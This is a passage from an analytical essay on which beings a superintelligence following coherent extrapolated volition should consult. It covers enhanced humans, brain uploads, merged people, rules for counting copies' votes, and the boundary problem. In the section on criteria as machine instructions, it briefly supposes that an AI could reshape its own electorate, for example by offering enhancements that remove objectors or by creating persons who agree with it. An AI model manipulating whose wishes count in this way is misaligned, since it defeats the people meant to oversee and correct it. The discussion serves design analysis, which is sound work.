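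The AI could instead help people understand, as supporters help disabled people make decisions. Enhanced people might not want to give up their complicated contracts or pay for simpler versions, but a superintelligence could probably explain things to each person at little cost. These explanations would help ordinary adults more than they would help Sesha Kittay, because ordinary adults can follow a long argument if someone breaks it into steps. They would still have to trust that the explanation was fair.

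A safer course is to have no test for human beings. The UN committee on disability rights already takes this position on voting. Mostaque reaches the same conclusion by comparing membership to a floor beneath an unequal economy. He argues that people can safely compete and lose as long as they always keep their membership, and that a community that discards one group of members has a precedent for discarding the next. Ordinary people who feel no particular concern for those with profound disabilities have a selfish reason to agree, since they may need the same protection later.

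### Whether to forbid radical enhancement

Some writers would avoid the problem by banning the creation of radically enhanced people. In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), the lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi propose an international treaty against cloning people and against genetic changes that children would inherit. They think such changes could produce a new species or subspecies. Its members might regard ordinary people as inferior and enslave or kill them, or ordinary people might attack first. The lawyers argue that no scientist, company or country has the right to take this risk alone, because everyone would bear it.

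No worldwide treaty of this kind exists. The Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention bars interventions that aim to change the genome of a person's descendants, but it binds only countries that have ratified it, and the United States, China and the United Kingdom have not.

Fukuyama, a political scientist, agrees that the danger is political. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he argues that people have equal rights because they share a human nature, which he doesn't reduce to reason or any other single ability. If biotechnology gave some people a different nature, people might stop believing in equal rights. He wants governments to allow treatments for disease but restrict enhancement. Hull's argument that no trait need be common to all humans makes it hard to say what this shared nature is, but Fukuyama could be right that people's belief in equality depends on their similarity to one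 another.

Bostrom replies to both in *In Defence of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He thinks enhancement would more likely produce a continuous range of people, overlapping with the unenhanced, than two separate camps. Societies already contain large differences in ability without the more able enslaving everyone else. He also distinguishes the dignity that entitles someone to basic respect from the dignity of an admirable character. Enhanced people could have the first kind without taking it from anyone, and might have more of the second. In his view, dignity depends on what someone is and could become, not on how she originated.

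The prediction of a continuous range is plausible if change is gradual, but less so if the important genes came on an extra chromosome that people either had or lacked. Bostrom is also encouraged by the way societies have extended rights to groups they once excluded. In those cases the people with power admitted others, whereas radical enhancement might eventually give the newcomers power. Ordinary people would then depend on rules both sides had accepted earlier.

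The dispute over enhancement continues. Cherry and Fan (2026), in *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity*, describe critics who accept medical treatment but not enhancement, and supporters who think enhancement may even be a duty because nature distributes talents so unequally.

The species criterion would work as a kind of penalty for breaking such a treaty, since parents who had children outside the species would know that an AI would ignore those children. But the penalty would fall on the children, who had no part in the decision.

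### People who do not exist yet

Baum notes that whether enhanced people ever exist may depend on who has standing before they exist. If a superintelligence follows the wishes of present humans, and most of them want human beings to stay as they are, it might prevent radical enhancement. If future enhanced people also had standing, the AI would have to weigh their wish to exist against present humans' preference.

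As evidence of what people want, Baum cites a 2016 Pew Research Center survey in which most Americans were wary of several enhancements. About two-thirds did not want a chip in their brain to improve their thinking. But they split almost evenly on editing a baby's genes to reduce the risk of serious disease, with 48% wanting it for their own child and 50% not wanting it.

Later surveys are more mixed. When Pew asked Americans in 2021 whether widespread gene editing of this kind would be good for society, 30% said yes, 30% said no and 39% were unsure. Using it to make babies more intelligent is less popular. In a Pew survey of twenty countries and territories published in 2020, a median of 82% called this a misuse of technology, but in India 64% thought it appropriate. An AI that deferred to all of humanity would have to count far more Indians than Americans. Americans may also be more willing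 to use the technology than to endorse it. In a survey published in *Science* in 2023, 38% said they would probably screen embryos and 28% said they would probably edit them to improve a child's chance of attending a leading college, if the service were free and safe.

None of these surveys measures what people would want after extrapolation, when the AI would in effect be consulting radically enhanced versions of us. Those versions might value enhancement more than we do, because they would have imagined what being enhanced is like. Baum finds it ironic that some supporters of CEV, including Bostrom, speak of giving standing only to humanity while also favouring a transition to posthumanity.

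Giving enhanced people standing before they exist also raises problems. Someone who doesn't exist has no wish to exist, and the AI could imagine endless kinds of enhanced people who would be glad to be alive. If each of them had a share, present humans would have almost none. Baum suggests that proxies could speak for future beings, as an absent voter can send a trusted associate. But unlike the associate, who can learn what the voter wants, a proxy for enhanced people would first have to decide which kind to represent, and that choice might determine whether that kind ever existed.

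Moret's rule for new minds avoids this problem, because enhanced people would get a say only once they existed. It is unfair to no one who exists, but it gives Agar's ordinary people a strong reason not to create enhanced people.

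## Uploaded people and people merged with machines

Radically enhanced people would still have living human bodies. An upload would have no body unless someone built or simulated one, and copying the original person's brain might have killed that person. A merged person would keep her body but do some of her thinking with machine parts.

### From a brain to a program

Whole brain emulation, the proposed way of making an upload, has three steps: scanning a brain, modelling it and running the model. Scanning starts with recordings of neurons firing in the living brain. After death, technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Programmers then write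 equations for when each neuron fires and adjust them until the model's activity matches the recordings. To run the model, they connect it to a real or simulated body that supplies sights and sounds and carries out its movements.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve the word "emulation" for a model that behaves like the original brain because the same causes are at work inside it. A model that gets the behaviour right in some other way is a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may copy the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory or report that it didn't. Companies already sell chatbots trained on dead people's messages. Such a chatbot would not be an upload, even though it could give a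 superintelligence a very convincing account of what the dead person would have wanted.

Nobody is close to uploading a human being. The largest piece of human brain whose neurons and connections scientists have mapped is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. It contains roughly 16,000 neurons, and by late 2025 people had fully checked only 104 of them. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about 16,500 dollars for the first worm to about 100 dollars for a young zebrafish, but at that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost 8.6 trillion dollars. A map alone would not be enough, because it doesn't show how strongly each connection acts. No one has recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain at once.

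Work toward uploading is most advanced in fruit flies. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a March demonstration by the San Francisco company Eon Systems, in which a model of 139,255 fly neurons made a simulated body walk and groom itself. The model's connections never change, so the fly can't form memories. In September Google publicized a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, made with the Janelia research campus. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* gives the count as 166,000 neurons. Hobbyists soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how these worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The maker of one video had trained his fly on a single song, and the fly hardly used its visual input.

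*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a summary of the longer report, suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, and that emulating a human brain is a far larger problem. This timeline is a weak guide to when a rule of standing would have to cover uploads, because a superintelligence could presumably do much of the remaining research itself. Uploads might therefore appear soon after the superintelligence did, when its rule was already in force.

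Devices that connect to a living brain are already in use. Neuralink said in September 2025 that twelve people had its implant, which lets paralysed people move a cursor by intending to move. The implant has 1,024 electrodes, about one for every 84 million neurons in the brain. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with motor neurone disease could speak through a computer that got about 97% of his words right. Their system estimated which speech sounds he was trying to make, and a language model chose the most likely words.

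Other implants send signals into the brain. Well over 100,000 people have received deep brain stimulation, mostly for Parkinson's disease. In 2018, a team led by Robert Hampson at Wake Forest recorded patterns of brain activity while patients memorized pictures, then played the patterns back through electrodes, which improved their scores on memory tests by about a third. This is probably the closest anyone has come to a machine part that helps a person think.

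### Whether a scanned person survives

Suppose Ruth, who is dying, has her brain scanned, and a program starts up that remembers her childhood and asks for her husband. Philosophers disagree about whether Ruth has survived. They are not writing about whose wishes an AI must heed, but designers have a reason to care about the answer. If the upload is Ruth, excluding it takes away a say she already had, whereas a new being would have to qualify for one for the first time.

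Eric Olson argues in *The Human Animal* (1997) that each of us is an organism, which survives as long as its vital functions, such as breathing and metabolism, continue. Its survival doesn't depend on memory or character. Ruth was once a foetus that remembered nothing, and she could have become a patient with no awareness. On this view, Ruth dies with her body, and the upload is something new that mistakenly believes it is her. In later work on uploading, Olson adds that transferring information about a thing doesn't move the thing itself. A workshop that received a perfect description of a chair could build another like it, but the first chair would stay where it was.

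If surgeons moved Ruth's cerebrum, the part of the brain that holds her memories and personality, into another woman's empty skull, most people would expect Ruth to wake up in that woman's body. Olson's view has the awkward implication that she would stay in her original body, even though it could no longer think.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) starts from psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that connect someone's life from day to day. He imagines a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys his body and builds an exact replica on Mars. The replica is psychologically continuous with the traveller. Then a newer machine scans the traveller without destroying his body, so he and his replica are alive at the same time. Both men are continuous with the original traveller, but they are two people, so they can't both be him. Parfit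 concludes that continuity is enough for identity only if it doesn't branch.

On this view, Ruth's upload would be Ruth if it were the only one, but not if someone in another building had started a second at the same moment. That is an odd thing for identity to depend on, and Parfit thought it showed that identity isn't what matters. He held that having a replica carry on one's life is about as good as surviving, whether or not there is a second replica. A designer who agreed could treat the upload as Ruth's successor without deciding whether it was Ruth.

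David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) describes three kinds of uploading, which lead people to different judgements about whether the uploaded person survives. In non-destructive uploading, the original person, say Ruth, is still alive when the program copied from her brain starts running. It seems obvious that the program isn't her, because she is sitting in the next room. Destructive uploading produces exactly the same program but kills Ruth, and it is hard to see how killing her could turn the program into her.

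In gradual uploading, surgeons replace 1% of a woman's brain each month with electronic parts that do the same job. She talks and works as usual throughout, and no single operation seems enough to end her life. After 100 months her whole brain is electronic, and she appears to have survived. But the surgeons could replace 1% every hour or every second, and at high enough speed the procedure is hardly different from destructive uploading.

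The two arguments give opposite answers about destructive uploading, so at least one of them is mistaken. Chalmers is most confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, and he would choose that method for himself. He also thinks an upload that preserved a brain's organization would be conscious, which matters to anyone who thinks a person must have feelings.

### What each rule says about an upload

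The species criterion excludes Ruth's upload because a program is not a living member of *Homo sapiens*, however the argument about identity is settled. If Parfit's view of identity is right, Ruth could lose her say between Monday and Tuesday because of a medical procedure, even though her opinions had not changed.

The capacity criterion includes the upload as long as the emulation works, whether or not the upload is Ruth. A poor scan might produce a stranger with few of Ruth's memories, and the stranger would still qualify if she could reason and was self-aware.

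Whether the upload is Ruth matters most for the descent criterion. If it is Ruth, it is the child of human parents and clearly counts. If it is a new being, it was copied from Ruth's brain and nobody gave birth to it. A designer who based standing on descent would have to choose between Olson and Parfit, and that is a large commitment to build into an AI that might never allow a correction.

The rule "human or person" admits Ruth's upload as a person, but it would exclude some other uploads. If doctors uploaded a woman with a profound cognitive disability, perhaps to save her from a fatal illness, the upload would be neither a member of the species nor a person, so she would lose her standing. Extending the rule to everyone who was ever a person would not help her. It would have to cover everyone who was ever human, which again raises the question of whether the upload is the same individual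 as the woman.

Mostaque's bar on duplication excludes uploads, and it makes no difference whether anyone has actually made a second.

Suppose Ruth's upload has run on one computer for thirty years. Nobody has ever copied it, copying is a crime, and the hardware erases itself if anyone tries to read out its data. She can die, and nobody could replace her. Mostaque's test still seems to exclude her, since a program is the kind of thing that engineers can copy. His discussion of *Battlestar Galactica*, whose robots become persons when they lose the means of coming back, suggests that she should pass because of the hardware. Her standing would then depend on a security feature, and she would lose it if someone found a way around that feature, even if they did nothing to her.

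Mostaque borrows this condition from Parfit, but Parfit would not support excluding Ruth. He requires that a person's life does not in fact branch. Ruth's hasn't, so on his account she is the same person she was before the scan. Mostaque's case for excluding her depends entirely on changing "does not branch" to "could not branch".

Quantum mechanics might help him, because it forbids anyone to copy an unknown quantum state exactly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested in 2013 that this could matter to personal identity if brains depend on such states. There would then be a fundamental physical reason why nobody could duplicate a human being. But a scan that missed those states would not have reproduced Ruth. If ordinary scanning captures everything important about her, she was as copyable before the scan as after it.

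Mostaque's account of property leads to a worse result. He relies on an old legal rule that someone who makes a new thing from another person's materials owns it, unless it can be turned back into those materials. The maker therefore owns wine made from another person's grapes, but not a statue made from another person's bronze, which can be melted down. A file can't be turned back into a brain, so the scanning company would own Ruth's upload from its first moment. Mostaque could answer that the law provides no way to acquire a human being, but that helps only if the upload is a human being. His worry about copying is more serious, because an upload that copied itself could outvote everyone else.

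### Ten billion copies

Suppose that Ruth's upload copies itself until 10 billion of her are running in a world of 8 billion biological humans. With enough computers, if every copy made another each hour, there would be more than 10 billion within 34 hours. A human couple whose descendants doubled every 25 years would need more than 800 years to reach that number.

In a paper on digital minds and society, Bostrom and Shulman (2022) conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either regulate their production or change the principle of one person, one vote. Three possible rules give very different results:

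| Rule | Votes held by the 10 billion | Their share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | 10 billion | 55.6% |
| One vote shared among all copies of an original | 1 | About 1 in 8 billion |
| Roll closed after the first upload, before the copying | 1, held by the first upload | About 1 in 8 billion |
| Roll closed after the copying | 10 billion | 55.6% |

One vote per copy treats each copy as the separate individual she will soon become. The objection is that anyone with enough money for computers could create enough copies to form a majority, so the result would depend on who owned the most hardware. Copies of one woman would also start with the same knowledge and blind spots, so 10 billion of them would add little to the wisdom of the crowd.

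Taking the votes away is troubling too. Baum writes that it would arguably be unjust to disenfranchise AI systems just to avoid being outvoted, and compares this to apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to the black majority. The comparison fits uploads at least as well, since the first upload came from a woman who was a citizen. But unlike black South Africans, the copies are a majority because one voter made them to win an election. This difference matters a great deal at first and less as time passes. None of the copies would have chosen to be made, and after forty years they would have different friends, jobs and politics.

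Making copies share one vote removes the reward for copying. On the first day, the shared vote also represents them fairly accurately, because they still agree about almost everything. Forty years later, it would give 10 billion different people the influence of one, while identical twins, who also began as one, have a vote each. Someone who stole Ruth's file and started a billion copies could also reduce her share of the vote to almost nothing.

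A better version would give each copy a share of its maker's vote. If the first upload made one copy, each would have half a vote. If that copy then made a billion more, they would divide its half between them, and the first upload would keep the other half. If a thief made copies, their shares would come from the thief's vote. But the first upload would still permanently lose half her vote for doing something that resembles having a child, and parents don't lose any of their vote when they have children.

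The simplest rule is to close the roll on a fixed date. Arbital's version of CEV similarly extrapolates only the people who exist at the start. This would stop anyone from gaining influence by making copies later, but it would also exclude everyone born later. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, that would be 2.6 billion people after twenty years. If the AI kept consulting those on the roll, the electorate would shrink as they died, and Ruth's upload might eventually be the last voter because uploads need not age. The date would also have to be a surprise, or people would rush to copy themselves before it.

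The problem is smaller under a rule of consent. One upload could block anything that affected her, and 10 billion copies who agreed with her could block nothing more. The copies would cause difficulty only as they diverged and began to object to different things.

Baum describes another way to protect a minority. Each US state has two senators regardless of its population, because the smaller states feared domination by the larger ones. An AI could similarly require a majority of biological humans and a separate majority of uploads. Neither group could then overrule the other, but while Ruth's upload was the only upload, it could veto the wishes of 8 billion people. Someone would also have to classify every voter as a biological human or an upload.

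These rules count individuals, but an upload could gain influence without copying itself. Baum recalls that Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from everyone who talked to it and picked up obscenities from a small group who talked to it most. If a superintelligence learned people's wishes from conversation, an upload could have a thousand conversations with it for each of ours by running a thousand times faster than a brain.

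Bostrom and Shulman also suggest in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that digital minds could have nearly all resources and still leave a small fraction that would make biological humans very well off. That is a promising way to protect biological humans' interests, but it would not give them a say, and they could still lose every vote about what happened to their share.

### Replacing a brain part by part

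Nadia has the gradual procedure that Chalmers describes, and loses 1% of her biological brain each month. At the end of the hundred months she still has her own living body. Later she gives that up too, and runs on a computer. The rules withdraw her standing at different points:

| Rule | Half the brain replaced | Whole brain replaced, body alive | No body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species criterion | Counts | Disputed | Does not count |
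| Descent criterion | Counts | Counts | Counts if she is still Nadia |
| Capacity criterion | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Mostaque's bar on duplication | Probably counts | Does not count if the parts can be read | Does not count |

Under the species criterion, Nadia's status depends largely on what counts as keeping an organism alive. Most US states treat someone as dead when all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem, have permanently stopped. Read literally, this standard could make Nadia legally dead at the last operation, even if she could still speak for herself. A judge would more likely say that her brain's functions continue in the new parts, just as a heart keeps beating with a pacemaker. But if a machine can take over the work of the brain without ending the organism, other machines could take over from the heart, the lungs and the liver. The criterion would then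 need to specify how much living tissue a human being must have, which biologists have never had a reason to decide.

Under the capacity criterion, Nadia keeps her standing as long as each new part does what the old one did. If the sixtieth operation damaged her ability to reason, she could lose her say, as she could after a stroke.

Mostaque refuses to judge hybrids by how much of them is biological, but his test for duplication still makes that proportion matter. After fifty months, engineers could copy the electronic half of Nadia's brain but not the other half, so there could not be two of her. After ninety-nine months, only the last 1% of living tissue would prevent them from copying her. The final operation would change her less than a bad night's sleep, but it would make her copyable and, on his account, remove her from the human community.

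A strict reading of Olson's view has a strange implication much earlier. If Nadia is an organism, and an electronic part never becomes part of an organism, then after fifty months something that isn't Nadia is doing half of her thinking. Most people would say the parts have become hers. That is easier to accept when the parts only replace what she lost than when they help her decide and somebody else controls them.

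### Whose judgement a company's component delivers

Something like this already happens with speech implants. When the implant's language model picks the most likely word, it is usually the one the patient meant, and he can correct it if it isn't. Over thousands of sentences, though, the model may make him sound slightly more like everyone else. If the component helped him weigh reasons instead of choosing words, mistakes would be harder to notice, because he would be using it to look for them.

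Doctors have faced a version of the problem with deep brain stimulation. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutch man with severe Parkinson's disease. With the stimulator on, he could move but was manic and got into serious trouble. When it was off, he could think clearly but was bedridden. His doctors judged him competent to decide only when it was off, so they asked him then which he preferred. He chose to have it on and to live in a psychiatric hospital.

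That was a sensible way to find out what he wanted, and an AI could likewise turn off a merged person's components before asking the person about them. This works only if enough of the person remains to answer, and after fifty months, turning off Nadia's electronic parts would be like removing half her brain.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that part of a person's mind can lie outside the head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address there, while another person, Inga, remembers it. Otto always carries the notebook, finds things in it easily, trusts it without checking, and accepted each entry when he wrote it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga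 did.

If they are right, a designer can't solve the problem by ignoring everything that isn't brain tissue. An AI that disregarded Otto's notebook would misunderstand what he believes, and one that disregarded Nadia's components would be consulting a person who no longer exists. On this thesis, merged people are also less unusual, because someone who relies on a phone as Otto relies on his notebook has already partly merged with a machine.

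Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that being closely connected to a mind doesn't make something part of it. The objection has some force when applied to Otto's notebook, which he has to read, but less when applied to a component that has replaced Nadia's own neurons and does what they did.

Even if the thesis is true, it settles only whether the judgement is Nadia's, not whether someone has tampered with it. If a stranger secretly changed the address in the notebook, the resulting false belief would still be Otto's own. Likewise, if a company adjusted Nadia's component to make its products seem trustworthy, she would sincerely believe they were, and an AI that read her mind perfectly would report that as her opinion.

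The effect could be as large as that of copying. Suppose 3 billion people use one company's component, and an update moves 300 million of them from one side of a question to the other. If the world's 8 billion people had been evenly split, the vote would become 4.3 billion to 3.7 billion. The update would add no voters, so a rule about who has standing could not prevent this shift.

The company would also have power over each of its customers. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had an experimental implant that warned her of seizures in time to take medication. She came to feel that she and the device had become one. When its maker ran out of money, she had to have it removed, although she had tried to buy it. A voter who could lose part of her mind in this way would have a strong reason not to vote against the supplier's interests.

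Newspapers, schools and parents also shape people's opinions without asking first, so outside influence alone can't disqualify a judgement. But an update to the machine components of merged people can change billions of them overnight and leave them no way to notice. A designer could count a merged person's judgement as her own if she could find out what her component did and change supplier, and if nobody could alter it without her agreement. Clark and Chalmers's "The Extended Mind" supports this with its condition that Otto, who relies on a notebook for memory, accepted each entry. If these conditions weren't met, the merged person should keep her standing, since she would be the victim, but the AI would have reason to correct for the interference when it measured her wishes.

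CEV is meant to provide such a correction, because it is based on what Nadia would want if she knew more, including how the company had adjusted her. But she would consider that information using the component the company had adjusted. The AI could remove the bias first, but to do so it would have to decide which of her opinions were really hers.

The AI might also supply the components. A superintelligence could probably make better ones than any company, and people who wanted to keep up would have good reason to accept them. If Nadia used them, the AI would be asking her for a judgement it had partly produced, and nobody could tell from her answer alone whether it was deferring to her.

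## How much depends on the first definition

Nobody has yet made an enhanced person or an upload, so designers could leave both out of the first definition and let the people it includes decide about newcomers later. If that worked, a mistake in the first definition would do little harm, and most of the disputed cases could wait.

### The case for starting narrow

Yudkowsky starts CEV from the people alive today and lets their extrapolated majority decide whether chimpanzees become citizens. He argues more generally that designers should begin with a procedure that can turn into the alternatives. For example, he would extrapolate everyone together, because the group could later decide to give each individual her own wish. An AI that served each individual separately from the start could never gather them to change the arrangement, which he calls a "one-way hatch". By the same reasoning, a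 small electorate seems the safer starting point because it can vote to grow, while one full of copied minds is unlikely to vote to shrink.

Arbital uses a similar idea to answer people who want other mammals in the extrapolation base from the beginning. If including them is right, humans who knew more and had thought longer would realize this, and the AI would include them. If those humans would not include them, the demand was a mistake. The same argument would cover uploads, or a machine like Emma.

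The second half of this argument depends on a theory about the word "right". In Arbital's account, someone who asks what is right is asking what an idealized version of herself would want, and it is unlikely that all humans are asking the same moral question. A vegan's idealized self might want pigs included while most people's idealized selves did not. Including pigs would then be right in her sense of the word, but the AI would still leave them out. If the theory also applies to the superchimp, what is right in its sense depends on its own extrapolated wishes, which the AI never consults.

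Yudkowsky is more cautious. He thinks different starting definitions might all lead to the same endpoint, or to several endpoints that each look best by their own standard. He would accept either as long as the result is a nice place to live, but who judges whether it is nice also depends on the first definition.

The focal-point argument is also in tension with the claim that the first definition hardly matters. If everyone could rely on extrapolated humanity to correct the boundary later, rival groups would have much less reason to fight over where it is first drawn.

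### Who votes on who votes

Baum objects that a group can't decide who belongs until it has members. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. A vote to choose those members would need voters too, so someone has to name the first group without a vote. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

They differ more on whether the first group can be trusted to correct the designers' mistakes. Yudkowsky's example of a selfish majority that disenfranchises the rest gives reason for doubt. If 80% of humanity were this selfish, they might also allow anyone with enough computing power to create minds and torture them, since the voters would lose nothing by it. The tortured minds would be worse off than the outvoted 20%, who at least had a say at first.

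Yudkowsky won't try to prevent this by writing a bill of rights into the first version, because he expects he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He hopes the system humanity chooses to replace CEV will include a bill of rights.

Yudkowsky does allow an off switch. The programmers might appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge could stop a majority from disenfranchising everyone else, but could also block a good extension of standing. A judge from 1800 might well have rejected the America of 2000. Yudkowsky imagines that some Americans of 1800 would be horrified that white voters in each state could no longer decide whether black people were people, and he thinks that most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage.

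### When men voted on women

Both sides can use Baum's example of women's suffrage. New Zealand's all-male parliament gave women the vote in 1893, and all-male electorates did the same in many other countries. The men gave up about half their voting power, which shows that a narrow first group can admit a very large second one.

Switzerland shows how long voters can take to extend the vote to people they have excluded. In 1959, about two-thirds of the men who voted rejected women's suffrage in federal elections, and in 1971 about the same share accepted it. The men of one canton, Appenzell Innerrhoden, still refused to let women vote on cantonal matters in 1990, when the Federal Supreme Court overruled them.

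Swiss men changed their minds about women's suffrage between 1959 and 1971, though women had become no more fit to vote. Yudkowsky's method of extrapolation is a good answer to this delay, because it is meant to ask what the men of 1959 would think if they knew more and had talked for longer.

But women helped change men's minds about suffrage. They petitioned, marched and, in Britain, went to prison. They were also the voters' wives and mothers. In 1920 Tennessee became the last state needed to ratify the amendment that gave American women the vote, after Harry Burn, a 24-year-old legislator, switched sides. He was carrying a letter from his mother asking him to support it. An AI that extrapolated only men's views would have to decide whether to model the women who argued with them, and the men's conclusions might depend on that choice.

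Some future outsiders would have similar advantages. An upload like Ruth's might have a husband and children among the voters, and enhanced people would have unenhanced parents, at least at first. Emma would have no relatives among the voters. No excluded group could put much pressure on a superintelligence by striking, because it wouldn't need their work.

Electorates can also shrink. New Jersey's constitution of 1776 let women with enough property vote, but the state's legislature took that right away in 1807. Women there did not regain it until 1920, after everyone who had lost it had died. Later legislatures could repeal most of the laws that men had passed in the meantime, but a superintelligence might do things in its first few years that nobody could undo.

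### One proposal, five counts

A small example shows how much the first definition can change a result. In a community of 1,000 people, 900 are unmodified. Fifty are enhanced and can no longer have children with the others. Ten have a profound cognitive disability and vote through proxies. The other forty are uploads, each running as fifty copies, for a total of 2,000 copies.

Only the enhanced people and the uploads support a proposal, and everyone else, including the proxies, votes against it. In the table, the species criterion uses the interbreeding definition, and the capacity criterion excludes the ten people with a profound cognitive disability.

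| Rule | Votes for | All votes | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 0 | 910 | 0% |
| Descent, without uploads | 50 | 960 | 5.2% |
| Human or person, one vote per upload | 90 | 1,000 | 9.0% |
| Capacity, one vote per upload | 90 | 990 | 9.1% |
| Capacity, one vote per copy | 2,050 | 2,950 | 69.5% |

The proposal passes only in the last row. Moving from the species criterion to the capacity criterion raises its support from 0% to 9%, while giving each copy a vote raises it from 9% to nearly 70%. In a majority vote, the rule for copies can therefore matter more than the choice between species and capacity. The proposal would lose 890 to 900 if each upload ran as 21 copies, but win 930 to 900 with 22.

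The difference between no votes and fifty could be decisive in CEV, even though it looks trivial here, because CEV also considers how strongly people feel. Suppose that each enhanced person cares twenty times as much about the proposal as each opponent does. If the AI simply multiplied votes by strength of feeling, the descent criterion would give the proposal 1,000 points against 910. Under the species criterion, the proposal would still have no points, because the enhanced people would have no votes to multiply.

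Now suppose the proposal is to adopt the capacity criterion with one vote per copy. An electorate chosen by species rejects it unanimously, while one that already includes the copies confirms it by more than two to one. Each electorate keeps the rule that selected it, a simple case of the separate endpoints that Yudkowsky thought possible.

The example assumes that nobody in the majority supports the outsiders. If 456 of the 910 voters chosen by species had wanted to admit them, they would have been admitted, as eventually happened in Switzerland. So a narrow first definition is fairly safe for outsiders who have many supporters among the voters, and much less safe for those who don't.

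### The criteria as instructions to a machine

A designer also has to consider how a machine would apply each rule. When people apply a vague rule badly, they can argue about it afterwards, but a superintelligence might act on its own interpretation before anyone objected. It might also find ways to change who counts as human under the rule.

| Criterion | Where it comes in degrees | Who can check it | How an AI might change the roll |
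|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Gradual enhancement, part-human animals | Any genetics laboratory, in ordinary cases | Offer people changes that end interbreeding |
| Descent | Mixed ancestry | A laboratory or a birth registry, for recent generations | Encourage some families to have more children |
| Capacity | Every ability it tests | Often only the AI, for unfamiliar minds | Create persons who agree with it |

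The species criterion would let an AI exclude people whose objections it found inconvenient by offering them the enhancement, since accepting it would remove them from the electorate. Letting people keep the standing they had before enhancement would prevent this, but it would not help their children.

The capacity criterion is the hardest to check, especially if a person must have feelings. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, which Google DeepMind published in June 2026, says that disagreement about whether AI systems are conscious could be deep and hard to resolve. Some people might form emotional bonds with an AI and conclude that it is conscious, while others would find the idea absurd. The paper recommends continuing public deliberation, which might uncover points that both sides can accept. That is sensible advice for a society with time to deliberate, but a superintelligence would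 need a list of members from the start.

Asking candidates for personhood whether they have experiences might not help. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of 67 experts, asked what proportion of digital minds (a term that usually covers AI systems and brain emulations) would systematically deny having experiences that they did have. Among the 52 experts who answered, the median was 11.5%, but they disagreed so widely that the mean was 23%.

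Errors in the first list also differ in how easily people could undo them. Arbital warns that including a group may make a mistake permanent. This warning is strong for groups that are very large or can multiply quickly, and weak for small groups that can't. In the community of 1,000, if it was a mistake to let proxies vote for the ten people with a profound disability, the other 900 voters could correct it the next day. But correcting a mistaken decision to count copies separately would require the copies to vote away their own majority.

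Wrongly excluding someone is easy to undo only if she still exists when the voters change their minds. If the 910 voters chosen by species decided to delete the uploads, no later vote could admit them. A milder decision, such as altering the uploads so that they no longer wanted a say, could also be permanent.

Designers who started with a narrow group could forbid the AI to destroy or permanently alter anyone whose standing was in dispute. This rule could cover many doubtful cases, because protecting someone, unlike giving them a vote, doesn't reduce anyone else's share of influence. Yudkowsky would probably object that this is a right written in by the programmers. But he also says that the first procedure should not begin with irreversible steps, and deleting the people it left out would be one.

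### What people would choose

Researchers have mostly asked people whom they would rescue, which concerns moral status rather than whose wishes an AI should heed. The results still give some idea of which rule people would find natural.

In one of the six experiments in *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022), 250 Americans recruited online were asked who should receive a life-saving medicine. The options included a chimpanzee with some language and a basic sense of right and wrong, and a human with neither. The researchers told them that both could suffer equally. Two-thirds chose the human, 14% chose the chimpanzee, and the rest thought either choice was equally right.

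Another 253 people considered chimpanzees whose minds scientists had enhanced, in some cases beyond the human level. Ability had some influence on their choices, but species had more. Even when the chimpanzee had the greater abilities, 53% chose the human and 29% chose the chimpanzee.

The same experiment included choices between two humans, some of whom had abilities far above today's range. About half the participants would save the more able human, and 47% thought both choices were equally right. In the experiment without enhancement, 67% had been neutral between a more able and a less able human. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the worry that enhancement would make people less willing to treat one another as equals.

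A third experiment tested the idea that individuals count because of what is normal for their kind. Caviola and colleagues asked 559 people to choose between humans and invented aliens called Atlans. Some participants read that Atlans normally have minds like ours, and others that they normally have much simpler ones. In the two versions, 55% and 60% favoured the humans, which was not a significant difference. When the alternative was a monkey, 85% favoured the humans. People may have a special bias against animals, which would not necessarily extend to uploads.

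The result most relevant to AI came from varying who did the rescuing. About half of the 214 participants were asked about a human rescuer, and 56% of them said the rescuer should save a human over an equally intelligent Atlan. The others were asked about an Atlan rescuer, and 40% said it should save its fellow Atlan. When the Atlan had to choose between a human and a member of a third species, 72% said it should flip a coin and 18% said it should save the human.

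Many participants therefore seem to share Williams's view that loyalty to humanity is something humans owe one another. A superintelligence is not a member of our species, so it resembles the Atlan choosing between strangers more than it resembles a human rescuer. These answers give little support to the idea that a machine should favour humans because humans matter more, but they are compatible with humans building a machine to act on human loyalties.

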